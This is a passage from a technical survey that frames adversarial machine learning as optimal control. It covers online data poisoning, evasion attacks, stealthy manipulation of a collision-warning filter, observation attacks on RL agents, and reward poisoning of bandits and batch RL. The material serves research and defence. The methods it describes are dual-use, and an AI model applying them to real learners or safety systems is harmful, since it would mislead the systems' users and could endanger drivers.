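3. Have a nonlinear solver choose all h altered items at once, with the learner's update rule as a constraint, so as to minimise the discounted cost over those h steps.
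4. Send the learner the first altered item and discard the rest of the plan.

The plan leaves out everything after step h and is computed as if one randomly sampled future were certain. The solver also searches only locally, so it can stop at a plan that is locally optimal but not the best overall. Replanning after every item reduces the effect of errors in the sampled future, because the attacker acts on only the first step of each plan.

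This method needs the update rule in a form the solver can differentiate, and enough time between items to compute a plan. With 30 features and h = 80, the solver must choose 2,400 feature values for each plan.

### Learning a policy

In the second method, the attacker trains a policy in advance by simulating the victim on recorded data. The training uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One neural network, the actor, takes the model and the incoming item and outputs an altered item. A second network, the critic, estimates the discounted cost that follows from an action in a given state. The critic improves by comparing its estimates with the simulated costs, and the actor improves by shifting its outputs towards actions with lower estimated costs.

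Once trained, the policy needs only one pass through the actor network per item. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 items recorded before the attack and never updated it. They recommend planning when the problem is of moderate size and the learner updates rarely, such as once a day, and a learned policy when the problem is large and updates are frequent.

The weak point is the size of the state, which includes every parameter of the victim. Margiotta and colleagues also tried a reinforcement-learning attacker. They found the state of even a two-layer network too large, so they let the attacker observe only the network's last layer.

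### What the experiments found

The synthetic test used soft k-means, a learner that groups unlabelled numbers around centres. Each new item pulls every centre towards it, the nearest one most strongly. The data came from two overlapping clusters around −1 and +1, and the victim's centres started at −2 and +2. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3, so clean data moved the centres away from the attacker's targets. The learning rate was 0.01, κ was 10 and γ was 0.99.

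| Attacker | Discounted cost after 500 items |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Planning | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's saving, while the other two achieved more than 99%, so knowing the whole stream in advance helped very little. This makes sense because all items come from one fixed distribution and each moves a centre at most 1% of the way towards it, so random differences between items average out.

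Zhang and colleagues computed the clairvoyant figure with the same kind of local solver, so "near-clairvoyant" means close to the best plan found, which may not be the best possible plan.

Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tasks with real data, five on k-means and five on logistic regression, where the attacker could change features but not labels. Each attack lasted 300 items, and they set the planner's look-ahead so that its total running time did not exceed the policy's training time. In seven tasks this allowed an 80-step look-ahead, and the planner matched the clairvoyant attacker. In the other three, all on logistic regression, the look-ahead had to drop to 20 steps, and the learned policy did better than the planner. In all ten tasks, the greedy attacker was barely better than no attack.

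Zhang and colleagues used small victim models, with at most 60 parameters, and compressed the larger datasets to 30 features. The attacker could alter every item, and the learner had no defence.

### A discrepancy in the greedy comparison

The cost printed for logistic regression is the squared change to the features minus κ·cos(w(t), w*), where the cosine measures how closely the model aligns with the target. But w(t) is the model before the update, so changing the current item can't affect it. A greedy attacker who minimised the formula as printed would leave every item unchanged, with the same cost as no attack.

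For k-means, the printed formula computes the cost from the model after the update, so the greedy attacker has a reason to act. Zhang and colleagues report that greedy attacks have a slightly lower cost than no attack on all ten datasets, including the logistic regression tasks. The experiments therefore most likely used the updated model for logistic regression too, which would make the printed formula for that case an error. Using the model before the update only delays the cost by one step for an attacker who plans ahead, but it leaves a greedy attacker with no reason to attack. Margiotta and colleagues include the next step's harm in their definition of greedy for this reason.

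### Why planners pay early

In the k-means test, the planner first made large alterations, at a high cost, and then held the centres near the target with smaller ones. The running mean from the section on linear learners shows why. Suppose η = 0.01, every clean item is 0, and the attacker wants the mean to be 1. The attacker's cost per step is u² + 10(w − 1)², where w is the updated mean, and γ = 0.99. These are the settings of the k-means test, and this version has an exact solution.

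| Attacker | First item | Mean settles at | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Greedy | 0.10 | 0.09 | 908 |
| 20-step look-ahead | 1.50 | 0.63 | 424 |
| 80-step look-ahead | 2.43 | 0.82 | 371 |
| Unlimited look-ahead | 2.48 | 0.83 | 371 |

An item moves the mean by only 1% of its value, so it does little harm at the next step. But most of that shift remains 50 steps later, and it does harm at every step in between. The greedy attacker counts only the harm at the first step, while a planner counts all of it. Early shifts have the most steps ahead of them, so the planner alters items most at the start. Once the mean is near the target, items of about 0.83 are enough to keep it there.

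The table also suggests why 80 steps sufficed in the experiments and 20 did not. With γ = 0.99, more than four fifths of the total discount weight lies beyond step 20. A 20-step planner leaves out that weight and so chooses an attack that achieves too little.

### When only the final model counts

If harm counts only at the end, an early shift brings the attacker no benefit along the way and partly fades before the end. The attack that takes the least effort therefore puts most of that effort into the later steps. The three-step attack on the running mean had this kind of goal, and its best items doubled at every step.

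Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, observed both patterns on the same learners. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance but can change only a limited number of items, so it has to choose which ones. It uses the chain rule to compute how each item affects later models, working backwards through the updates as in a co-state calculation. The victim was online logistic regression on four datasets, including handwritten digits and Spambase.

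With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream when the attacker's objective depended only on the final model. When it depended on every model along the way, they concentrated on the beginning, although one of the methods spread them out more on the image datasets. The best strategy for this objective was usually to alter a block of items at the start and then reinforce the effect with occasional changes later.

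When the learning rate fell quickly, as η₀/(λt), both goals favoured attacking at the beginning. The regularisation penalty alone explains much of this. It shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − η₀/t at step t, so the influence of item t on the final model is roughly proportional to t^(η₀−1). If η₀ is ½, the first of 100 items has ten times the influence of the last. A goal set for the final model therefore delays the attack only if the learner forgets early items faster than its learning rate falls.

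### When greedy attacks are good enough

Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks nearly useless, whereas Margiotta and colleagues found them almost as good as clairvoyant ones. Much of this contradiction disappears if the greedy attacker weights the next step's harm more heavily. In the running-mean example, multiplying that harm by 30 lowers the greedy attacker's cost from 908 to 376, which is within 2% of the optimum and better than 20-step planning. The attacker still looks only one step ahead, but the larger weight accounts for effects that last beyond that step.

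Margiotta and colleagues calibrated this weight, but Zhang and colleagues did not. For the linear students, the theoretical value was 50. The attacker can find a suitable value by simulating the learner on past data.

A calibrated greedy attacker still does not plan ahead. In the running-mean example, a weight of 50 brings the mean to 0.83, the same value that unlimited planning reaches, but the first item is 4.8 and the total cost is about 415. The attacker makes larger changes than it needs to because it counts each item's full future effect but ignores the effect of later items. Margiotta and colleagues also found that greedy changes were typically larger than clairvoyant ones. Their calibrated greedy attack still had a lower cost than their reinforcement-learning attack, which had to learn the victim's dynamics from long data streams.

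The learning rate also matters. If η is 0.5 instead of 0.01, an uncalibrated greedy attacker brings the running mean to 0.83 and a planner brings it to 0.91. Most of an item's effect on a fast learner appears at once, so the greedy attacker overlooks little. Small batches help the attacker too, as the formula for linear students showed.

Calibration cannot fix a greedy attacker that moves in the wrong direction. The running mean has only one route to the target, so the attacker only has to choose how large a step to take. The least-squares learner has many routes, and the greedy attacker took the one that shrank the weights and then had to rebuild them. A larger penalty on the distance to the target would only have made it take larger steps along the same route.

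Greedy attacks do even worse when the payoff is delayed. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack whose early steps make the model more sensitive to one later batch, which then ruins the model in a single update. A greedy attacker considers only the harm from the next step, and so has no reason to take those early steps.

A greedy attack is worth taking seriously when the attacker wants to hold a learner near a target, can weight the next step properly, and does not need to accept worse results early to get better ones later. Zhang and colleagues' results show that an uncalibrated greedy attack is weak, but they are poor evidence that a learner is safe from attackers who can't plan.

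### Long sequences and later methods

Planning a whole sequence in advance becomes impractical when it has thousands of steps and each item must come from a fixed pool. Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, where they taught a small neural network to read English words aloud. They wanted the 10,000-word training sequence that would help it most with words it had not trained on. With a pool of 200 words, the number of possible sequences has more than 23,000 digits.

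They instead searched over pairs of distributions. One gives each word's probability at the start of training and the other at the end, and the probabilities change linearly in between. For a pool of 200 words, this leaves 398 numbers to choose. The method nudges these numbers in random directions, trains simulated learners on sequences drawn from the resulting distributions, and moves towards changes that lower the final error. It then draws many sequences from the best pair of distributions and keeps the best sequence.

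The changing distributions beat the best constant distribution and several based on word frequency. This is limited evidence for the value of order. The search for a changing distribution started from the constant one, so some of the gain may come from the extra optimisation. The start and end distributions were also similar, and Sen and colleagues measured success on the same words that the search had optimised for.

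Sen and colleagues mention poisoning only as a possible misuse. Scoring on the optimised words would not be a problem for a poisoner, who knows what the model should get wrong. The method needs no gradients through the learner, only the ability to simulate it many times. But it produces an open-loop plan and can miss attacks that depend on the exact order of a few items.

*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses feedback from control theory but does not plan ahead. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server, so a malicious participant can act in every round. The attack uses sliding mode control, a feedback method that keeps pushing a system back towards a chosen course, to set how far and how fast the shared model degrades. The attacker can also change the goal partway. The controller only follows the course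 it is given, so finding the optimal course still requires planning.

Learned attack policies have since often been used against reinforcement learners. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks from 2021 to 2025 in which the attacker does not know the environment's dynamics and learns what works by interacting with it. It also lists 2024 work on optimal attacks in the attacker's own decision process.

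## Attacks on inputs at test time

An evasion attack doesn't change the learner's parameters, so the control problem needs a different state, which can be the input, the signal passing through the network, or the environment that the model observes. How useful control theory is depends on which of these is the state.

### A single image

Zhu begins with image classification. A trained model h assigns a class to an image x, and the attacker wants the nearest image x′ that gets a different class:

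minimise distance(x, x′) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x′)

(The printed constraint compares h(x) with h(y), which is a misprint.) Zhu translates this into a control problem with one step.

- The state is the image, x(0) before the attack and x(1) after it.
- The control input u(0) is the list of changes to the pixels.
- The constraint set U contains the changes that keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
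- The dynamics are addition, x(1) = x(0) + u(0).
- The running cost is the distance between x(0) and x(1).
- The terminal cost is infinite if h(x(1)) = h(x(0)), and 0 otherwise.

A test-time attack can be correctly written as a control problem, but this doesn't make the attack easier to find. The dynamics are trivial, and all the difficulty is in the terminal cost, which contains the whole classifier. When the classifier is linear, basic geometry is enough to find the attack. Suppose it looks at two pixels and decides by the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. The image (1, 1) scores 5. The shortest way to the boundary is a move of length 1 at right angles to it, which ends at (0.4, 0.2), and any further step in that direction changes the class. For a deep network, the boundary has no simple formula, so attackers search for it with gradients, and the control formulation doesn't make that search easier.

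The attacker gains nothing by dividing the change into several steps, because the steps add up to the same change in any order. Zhu says the control view becomes more interesting when the attacker acts repeatedly and the order of the actions matters. For example, suppose an editing program limits pixel values to between 0 and 1 after every step. Brightening a pixel of 0.8 by 0.5 and then darkening it by 0.5 gives 0.5, while the reverse order gives 0.8, so the attacker has to plan the order of the steps.

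### Layers as time

A deep network processes an image one layer at a time, so even a single image passes through a sequence of states. Let x(0) be the image and x(t) the output of the t-th layer. Then

x(t+1) = f_t(x(t), θ_t)

where θ_t stands for the weights of one layer and the horizon T is the number of layers. The attacker acts only once, at the start, by replacing x(0) with x(0) + u. The co-state p(t) is the slope of the network's loss with respect to x(t), and the backward pass that computes it is ordinary backpropagation.

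*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2019) used this view to speed up adversarial training. The usual method at the time attacked every training image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change above a fixed limit. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

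The Pontryagin principle suggests a shortcut. The attacker's best perturbation u makes

p(1)·f₀(x(0) + u, θ₀)

as large as the limit on u allows. Only the first layer appears in this expression, and the later layers matter only through p(1). The algorithm therefore computes p(1) with one full pass, freezes it, and makes n updates to the perturbation using the first layer alone. It does this m times for each batch of images. The training step then uses the weight gradients from all m passes, whereas standard PGD training uses only the gradient at the final perturbation.

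The main test used a large image classifier, Wide ResNet34, trained on CIFAR-10. "Accuracy under attack" is the share of test images the classifier still classified correctly after a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD, 5 moves | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD, 10 moves | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
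| "Free" training, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| Frozen co-state, m = 5, n = 3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

The new method matched ten-move PGD in less than a fifth of the time, but the Pontryagin principle accounts for only part of this saving. "Free" training, a rival method from the same year, achieved most of it, and *You Only Propagate Once* describes that method as essentially its own algorithm with n = 1, that is, with no extra updates on a frozen co-state. Five-move PGD needs about as much computation per pass over the training data as the new method with m = 5 and n = 3, yet it took more than three times as long in total. The new method must therefore have needed fewer passes, probably because it uses every gradient to update the weights as well.

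Freezing the co-state also has a drawback, because p(1) goes out of date as the perturbation changes. Suppose the first layer doubles its input, a = 2(x + u), and the rest of the network gives a loss of −(a − 2)², which is highest at a = 2. At x = 0.5 and u = 0, a is 1 and the slope p(1) is 2. With a step size of 0.1, three updates with that frozen slope take a to 1.8, 2.6 and 3.4. The first update brings a close to the peak, but the third leaves the loss lower than at the start. If the slope were recomputed before each update, a would move steadily closer to 2.

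Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, proved the first convergence result for this algorithm, and their error bound has the same trade-off. One term shrinks exponentially with the total number of updates, mn, and another grows as (n − 1)² because the co-state is outdated. More full passes (m) always tighten the bound, but more updates per pass (n) help only up to a point. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with m = 5 and m = 10, accuracy under attack fell quickly once n was too large.

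The theorem describes the shape of this trade-off better than its size. It assumes that the loss has a single, well-curved peak within the permitted perturbations, and it requires smooth layers, which excludes networks with the popular ReLU activation. Its constants also grow exponentially with depth. For ten layers that can each double a small change in their input, the constant in the bound on the co-state error is about 70 billion. "Convergence" here means that the training gradient becomes small, up to an error caused by the outdated co-state and the unfinished attack.

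A defender can use the same view to intervene at every layer, while the attacker acts only at the input. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a feedback controller that corrects the signal before each layer processes it. The paper tests the controller against TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. On a task of classifying how two sentences relate, the attack cut the accuracy of the small language model DistilBERT from 87.2% to 24.7%. With the controller, DistilBERT scored 41.7% under the attack and 86.1% on clean text.

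### Steering a forecaster

In the image attack, time is only a way of describing the network's computation. Chen and Zhu studied an attack that really does unfold over time. The victim is a fixed autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values. The attacker nudges the series itself, so the forecaster correctly observes an environment that somebody has manipulated. In their main linear test, the environment was

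s(t+1) = 0.4s(t) − 0.3s(t−1) − 0.7s(t−2) + u(t) + noise

and the forecast of s(t+1), made at time t, was

ŷ(t) = 0.41s(t) − 0.29s(t−1) − 0.68s(t−2)

Left alone, this series swings up and down around zero. The attacker wanted forecasts that swung half as far. Write y*(t) for the forecast it wanted at time t, which Chen and Zhu set to half the value that the undisturbed, noise-free series would take next. The attacker minimised the expected value of

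the sum of (ŷ(t) − y*(t))² + the sum of r·u(t)²

where r, about 0.09 here, is the price of changing the series. Control engineers call this a tracking cost, because it penalises distance from a moving target.

One value of the series does not determine the next, so the state has to include the last three. Collect them in a vector v(t) = (1, s(t), s(t−1), s(t−2)), where the leading 1 allows for constant terms. The dynamics become v(t+1) = Av(t) + B(u(t) + noise), and the forecast is linear in v(t). The problem is therefore an LQR problem, and the lowest remaining cost is vᵀPv + q·v plus a constant. The best action is

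u(t) = −(2BᵀPAv(t) + Bᵀq) / (2(r + BᵀPB))

with P and q taken at time t+1. The attacker computes both in advance by working backwards from the end, as in the Riccati recursion for linear learners. The term with v(t) responds to where the series is now, and the term with q prepares for the targets still to come. The final action is always zero, since no forecast that the attacker cares about depends on it.

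An attacker can use the same method to target only the forecasts of one final day, or every forecast made at any time, by changing which errors count in the sum.

### How a greedy attack can be worse than none

Chen and Zhu ran 50 trials of 15 steps with different random noise. The attacker's mean cost was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the LQR attack and 1,492 with a greedy attack, which is about 11 times the cost of not attacking.

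The greedy attacker does worse here than it would by doing nothing, even though doing nothing is an option at every step. From any given position, the greedy action is at least as good for the next step as no action. But it also determines the next position, and here each greedy action leaves the attacker in a worse position than before.

The forecaster's weights explain why. The attacker controls only the newest value, which has a weight of 0.41, while a value two steps older has a weight of −0.68. To cancel the effect of an old value of 1 on the forecast, the attacker has to set the newest value to about 1.66. Two steps later, the attacker has to cancel the effect of that 1.66. Suppose changes carry no penalty, the target is always zero, and the last two values were 1 and 0. Hitting the target every time then requires values that grow out of control: 1.66, 1.17, 3.58, 4.48 and 9.1.

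When changes are penalized, the greedy attacker holds back a little, but the coefficients still imply long-run growth of about 22% per step, compared with 69% without a penalty. The remedy for greedy poisoners, weighting the next step's harm more heavily, would make this growth worse because it has the same effect as reducing the penalty. An attacker that plans ahead avoids the growth by accepting some error in the next forecast to keep the series manageable.

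Chen and Zhu also attacked a model of quarterly growth in US real GNP, fitted to data from 1947 to 1991. The attacker wanted all forecasts of growth in the tenth quarter to be close to 1%. The environment switches between four linear rules depending on recent growth, so it is nonlinear and LQR does not apply directly. The planner used model predictive control. At each step it replaced future noise with its average, approximated the dynamics as linear around its current plan, improved the plan with LQR, and repeated.

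| Attacker | Mean cost, linear test | Mean cost, GNP test (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 133.9 | 6.87 |
| Planning | 11.5 | 3.03 |
| Greedy | 1,492 | 3.23 |

In the GNP test, the greedy attacker achieved about 95% of the planner's saving, and the small difference was statistically significant. This forecaster gives the newest value a weight of 0.33 and the one before it 0.13, so each correction is smaller than the change it offsets, and the corrections shrink toward zero. An attacker who knows the forecaster's weights can check whether corrections will shrink this way before deciding whether planning is worth the effort.

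Both tests were whitebox. Chen and Zhu also tested an attacker who had to estimate the environment and the forecaster from observations.

### Attacking a collision warning without showing it

The forecasting attacker's objective penalized large changes but gave it no other reason to hide. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) adds an explicit stealth constraint. The victim is a simulated driver aid that tracks the car ahead and shows a red light when a crash is close. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts where the car should be, compares this with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference.

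- The state is the filter's estimate of the other car's distance, velocity and acceleration.
- The control input is a change to the camera's measurements. The radar's measurements stay untouched.
- The dynamics are the filter's update, which is linear in the old estimate and the new measurement.
- The running cost is the sum of squared changes.
- During a target interval, the system must show the light the attacker wants.
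- Before the target interval, it must show the same lights as it would have shown without an attack.

The last condition, the stealth constraint, is based on what the driver sees, so the attacker can shift the filter's estimate in advance as long as the light doesn't change. The altered measurements must also stay within physically plausible ranges. Comparing the camera with the untouched radar might reveal the attack, but the formulation doesn't include a detector that does this.

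Without the conditions on the lights, this would be another LQR problem. The conditions rule out a closed-form solution, and because the border of the red region is curved, they also make the problem non-convex. Ma and colleagues replaced the curved border with a stricter, straight one and allowed violations with a very large penalty. This gives a convex problem that always has a solution. The attacker solves it by model predictive control, using the motion model to predict future measurements.

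In the first of two simulated scenarios, the attack hid a real danger by suppressing ten consecutive red lights. This removed half a second of warning, enough to cause a crash if the driver took 1.2 seconds to react. An attacker who started at the beginning of the target interval failed to change one of the ten lights. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, the attacker changed all ten without changing the earlier lights, and needed about 40% less effort.

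The second scenario was a false alarm that made the driver brake in front of a following car. Without preparation, the red light came too late to cause a crash. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, the crash happened, but 14 of the 25 earlier lights turned from green to yellow. Ma and colleagues consider this a minor side effect, since drivers do not brake for yellow and many cars display only the red warning, but the yellow lights technically violated the attack's stealth constraint.

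They also report that planning beats a "greedy" attack, which in the first scenario changed 23 of the 25 earlier lights and used about 30 times as much effort. This comparison is weak because their greedy attacker pushes every measurement to its limit without weighing the cost, so it isn't greedy in the sense of minimising the current step's cost. The comparison between different preparation times is better evidence that planning helps.

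### Falsifying what a fixed policy observes

A trained agent, such as a robot controller, acts on its observations, and its actions change what it observes next. Suppose the agent has finished learning, so its policy is fixed, and an attacker can slightly falsify each observation. When the true state is s, the agent sees ŝ, which the attacker chooses from a set B(s) of permitted falsifications. The agent acts as if ŝ were the true state, but the environment's next state depends on s and the agent's action.

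Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, showed that the best attack is itself the solution to a Markov decision process. From the attacker's side, the agent is just part of the machinery. Once the attacker has chosen ŝ, the fixed policy gives the probability of each action, and the environment gives the probability of each next state. Combining the two gives

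probability of s′ = the sum over actions a of π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

where π is the agent's policy and p describes the environment. The next state therefore depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice, which is what a Markov decision process requires. The attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Write V(s) for the lowest expected reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, to which the attacker can hold the agent from state s. It satisfies a familiar equation:

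V(s) = the minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the average of (reward + γV(s′))

Applying this equation repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the right answer, so the attacker can compute the optimal attack exactly for a small environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this for a grid world in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The agent had a perfect route to its goal, stored in a table with no neural network involved. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by a single cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy itself was vulnerable because it was optimal only when the agent could trust its observations.

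For larger environments, the attacker in the 2021 paper is a second neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs no gradients from the victim, since it only has to run the victim's policy and observe the results. The tests used four simulated walking and running tasks and allowed only a small change to each sensor reading. The table gives the agent's average reward over 50 runs.

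| Task | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Value-based | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| Cheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The attack that changes the agent's action as much as possible at each step is close to greedy and doesn't consider whether the new action does lasting harm. The value-based attack uses an estimate of each action's long-run reward, which accounts for most of the additional damage. The learned attacker did best in every task. In the ant and cheetah tasks, the earlier attacks at worst brought the robot almost to a standstill, while the learned attacker made it run backwards, which earns negative reward. For the walker, the gain over the value-based attack was small compared with the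 variation between runs. A learned attacker isn't guaranteed to be optimal, so the true worst-case reward could be lower than any of these figures.

The agent's problem is harder. Even against a fixed attacker, the agent no longer knows the true state and may need to remember past observations to infer it. In the grid world, a policy with memory recovered almost all of the reward that the original policy had lost to the same attacker. If the attacker can adapt to each policy, a counterexample in the 2020 paper proves that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state.

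The simple decision process works only if the agent's action depends on the current observation alone. If the agent has memory, the attacker has to include the contents of that memory in the state, and may not be able to see them.

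## Attacks on learners that act

An agent that is still learning stores estimates of how much each action is worth. Every reward changes these estimates, so an attacker who alters rewards can steer what the agent does later. The agent's actions also determine which data it collects next, whereas the supervised learners in earlier sections received the same clean items whatever model they had learned.

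### Multi-armed bandits

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem of this kind. A learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. It doesn't know these averages and sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so it has to divide its pulls between exploring the arms and exploiting the one that looks best. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose news articles and advertisements. Two algorithms are especially common:

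- ε-greedy pulls the arm with the highest average so far, except that in round t it picks a random arm with probability ε(t), which typically falls like 1/t.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms that the learner has rarely pulled, and it grows slowly over time.

Zhu writes reward manipulation as a stochastic control problem.

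- The state consists of every arm's number of pulls and average reward, together with the arm the learner has just chosen.
- The control input u(t) is the amount the attacker adds to the reward before the learner sees it.
- The constraint set U contains all numbers, or a smaller set if, for example, rewards must be 0 or 1.
- The dynamics update the chosen arm's count and average, and then the algorithm picks the next arm. They are random because the clean rewards are random.
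- The running cost is u(t)² plus a fixed penalty whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the attacker's target.

The control problem doesn't need a horizon or a terminal cost. The state is small because both algorithms use only each arm's pull count and average reward. With ten arms, the state has 21 entries, even after a million rounds.

For example, suppose the target arm averages 0.5 and another arm averages 0.8 over four pulls. The learner pulls the other arm again, and the attacker adds u to the reward of 0.8. The arm's new average is (4 × 0.8 + 0.8 + u)/5, which equals 0.5 if u = −1.5, so the learner sees a reward of −0.7. Lowering all five rewards by 0.3 would have produced the same average with the same total change. Each later reward of 0.8 from that arm needs a change of only −0.3 to keep the average at 0.5. The total change therefore equals the gap between the arms times the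 number of pulls of the better arm.

If rewards can't be negative, the attacker has to replace three successive rewards with 0, which lowers the average to 0.64, then 0.53, then 0.46.

### Why a logarithmic cost is enough

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, attacked both algorithms without knowing any arm's true average. Their attacker never alters the target arm's rewards. When the learner pulls another arm, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to bring the arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The margin is necessary because the target's own average may fall later by chance. Against ε-greedy, after N pulls of the target, it is 2β(N), where

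β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) × log(π²KN²/(3δ)) )

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards and δ is the failure probability the attacker accepts. With two arms, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ten pulls of the target, the margin is about 0.28, and the change in the example grows from −1.5 to about −2.9.

Jun and colleagues proved that, with high probability, an attacker can make the learner pull the target arm in almost all of T rounds while changing the rewards by a total that grows only as log T. In a simulation with two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times with one.

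The attacker can succeed with few changes because it alters rewards only when the learner pulls a non-target arm, and bandit algorithms are designed to stop pulling arms that look bad. In the simulation, the learner explored with probability ε(t) = 1/t in round t, so it explored about ten times in 10,000 rounds and chose the non-target arm in about half of those. The attacker had to alter only about six rewards. Extending the run to 100 million rounds would only roughly double the exploration.

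Raising the target arm's rewards instead would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in every round in which the attack worked. In the same simulation, raising the target arm's reward by 0.1 in 9,994 rounds would add up to a change of about 1,000.

UCB needs an additional margin Δ₀ because its bonus keeps drawing it back to neglected arms. Once an arm's average is at least Δ₀ below the target's, the learner can choose that arm only if its bonus is larger than Δ₀. In the version that Jun and colleagues attacked, the bonus after N pulls is 3σ√(log t / N), so this requires

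N < 9σ² log t / Δ₀²

With σ = Δ₀ = 0.1, the full bound allows about 147 pulls of each non-target arm in ten million rounds. In one simulation of that length, the learner pulled the non-target arm twice.

A simpler attack subtracts a constant from every non-target reward. This works only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm, which the attacker doesn't know. The adaptive rule uses the observed rewards to adjust to the gap.

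Zhu (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, describes this greedy rule as a heuristic solution to the control problem. It works well because lowering an arm's average now never makes it harder to keep that average low later. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the cost of attacking UCB to the order of √(log T) and proved a lower bound that leaves little room for improvement. An attacker can also change which arm the learner's choice activates instead of changing the rewards. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, showed that this also steers UCB at logarithmic cost.

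These results assume that the attacker can intercept every reward. Jun and colleagues' attack also requires rewards with no lower limit, so it does not apply to clicks. They left bounded rewards to later work.

### Poisoning recorded rewards

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the current reward. In reinforcement learning it also affects the state of the environment, and therefore what the agent can earn later. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward, discounted by γ per step, from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

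Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average of the largest Q(s′, a′) over the next state s′)

where R is the expected reward. The best policy takes the action with the largest Q in every state.

A batch reinforcement learner learns from recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The victim in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* uses these records to estimate the environment's transitions and rewards, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can change only the recorded rewards, and wants the smallest change that makes the learner adopt a target policy π†.

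For a learner with finitely many states and actions, this bilevel problem has a nearly exact solution. The attacker already knows which policy the learner should end up with, so the "largest Q" in the equation above can only be the Q of the target action. Substituting this removes the maximum and leaves an equation that is linear in Q and the rewards. The attacker then adds the condition that the target action beats every other action by a margin ε:

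Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

The problem is now linear except for the measure of the attacker's effort, which is convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum. A solution always exists if the attacker can change rewards freely.

In one example, the environment has two states. Staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The data contain one record for each state and action. The attacker wants the agent always to move, with a margin of ε = 1, and minimizes the square root of the sum of squared reward changes. The optimal attack swaps the rewards, so that staying gives 0 and moving gives 1, and the minimum is 2. For a general ε the minimum is 1 + ε, so the margin accounts for half of the total here. Lowering all four rewards by 1 would also be a change of size 2, but the agent would still prefer to stay.

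The paper proves bounds on the attack's cost. The attacker can compute these bounds from the clean data, but they are loose, allowing any cost from 0.1 to 3.8 in this example. In a larger test, the attack rerouted an agent through a maze at a cost of 2.64, while the size of the original rewards was 21.61 by the same measure.

### Controllers designed from recorded data

The second victim in the same paper is a controller for a linear system, s(t+1) = As(t) + Ba(t) + noise. It records the system's states s, inputs a and rewards, and estimates A, B and a quadratic loss by least squares. It then solves the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem for those estimates, which gives a linear rule a = Ks + k.

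The gain K normally comes from the Riccati equation, which is nonlinear. As in the previous case, though, the attacker already knows the K it wants, and fixing K makes the equation linear in the remaining unknowns, which are the loss matrices and the matrix that describes the remaining loss. The learner's loss estimate is still a constrained optimisation inside the attacker's problem. The paper makes the whole problem convex by imposing stricter conditions on the attacker, so the attack it finds may not be optimal. The target policy must also be optimal for some quadratic loss.

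The test used 400 recorded steps from a simulated vehicle that should drive to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to drive to (0, 1) instead. The poisoned controller learned the target policy at an attack cost of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the size of the original rewards. The vehicle steers towards either destination in the same way, so the gain K hardly had to change and nearly all of the difference was in the constant k. Different losses can also produce the same policy, so the attacker can choose one with a low attack cost.

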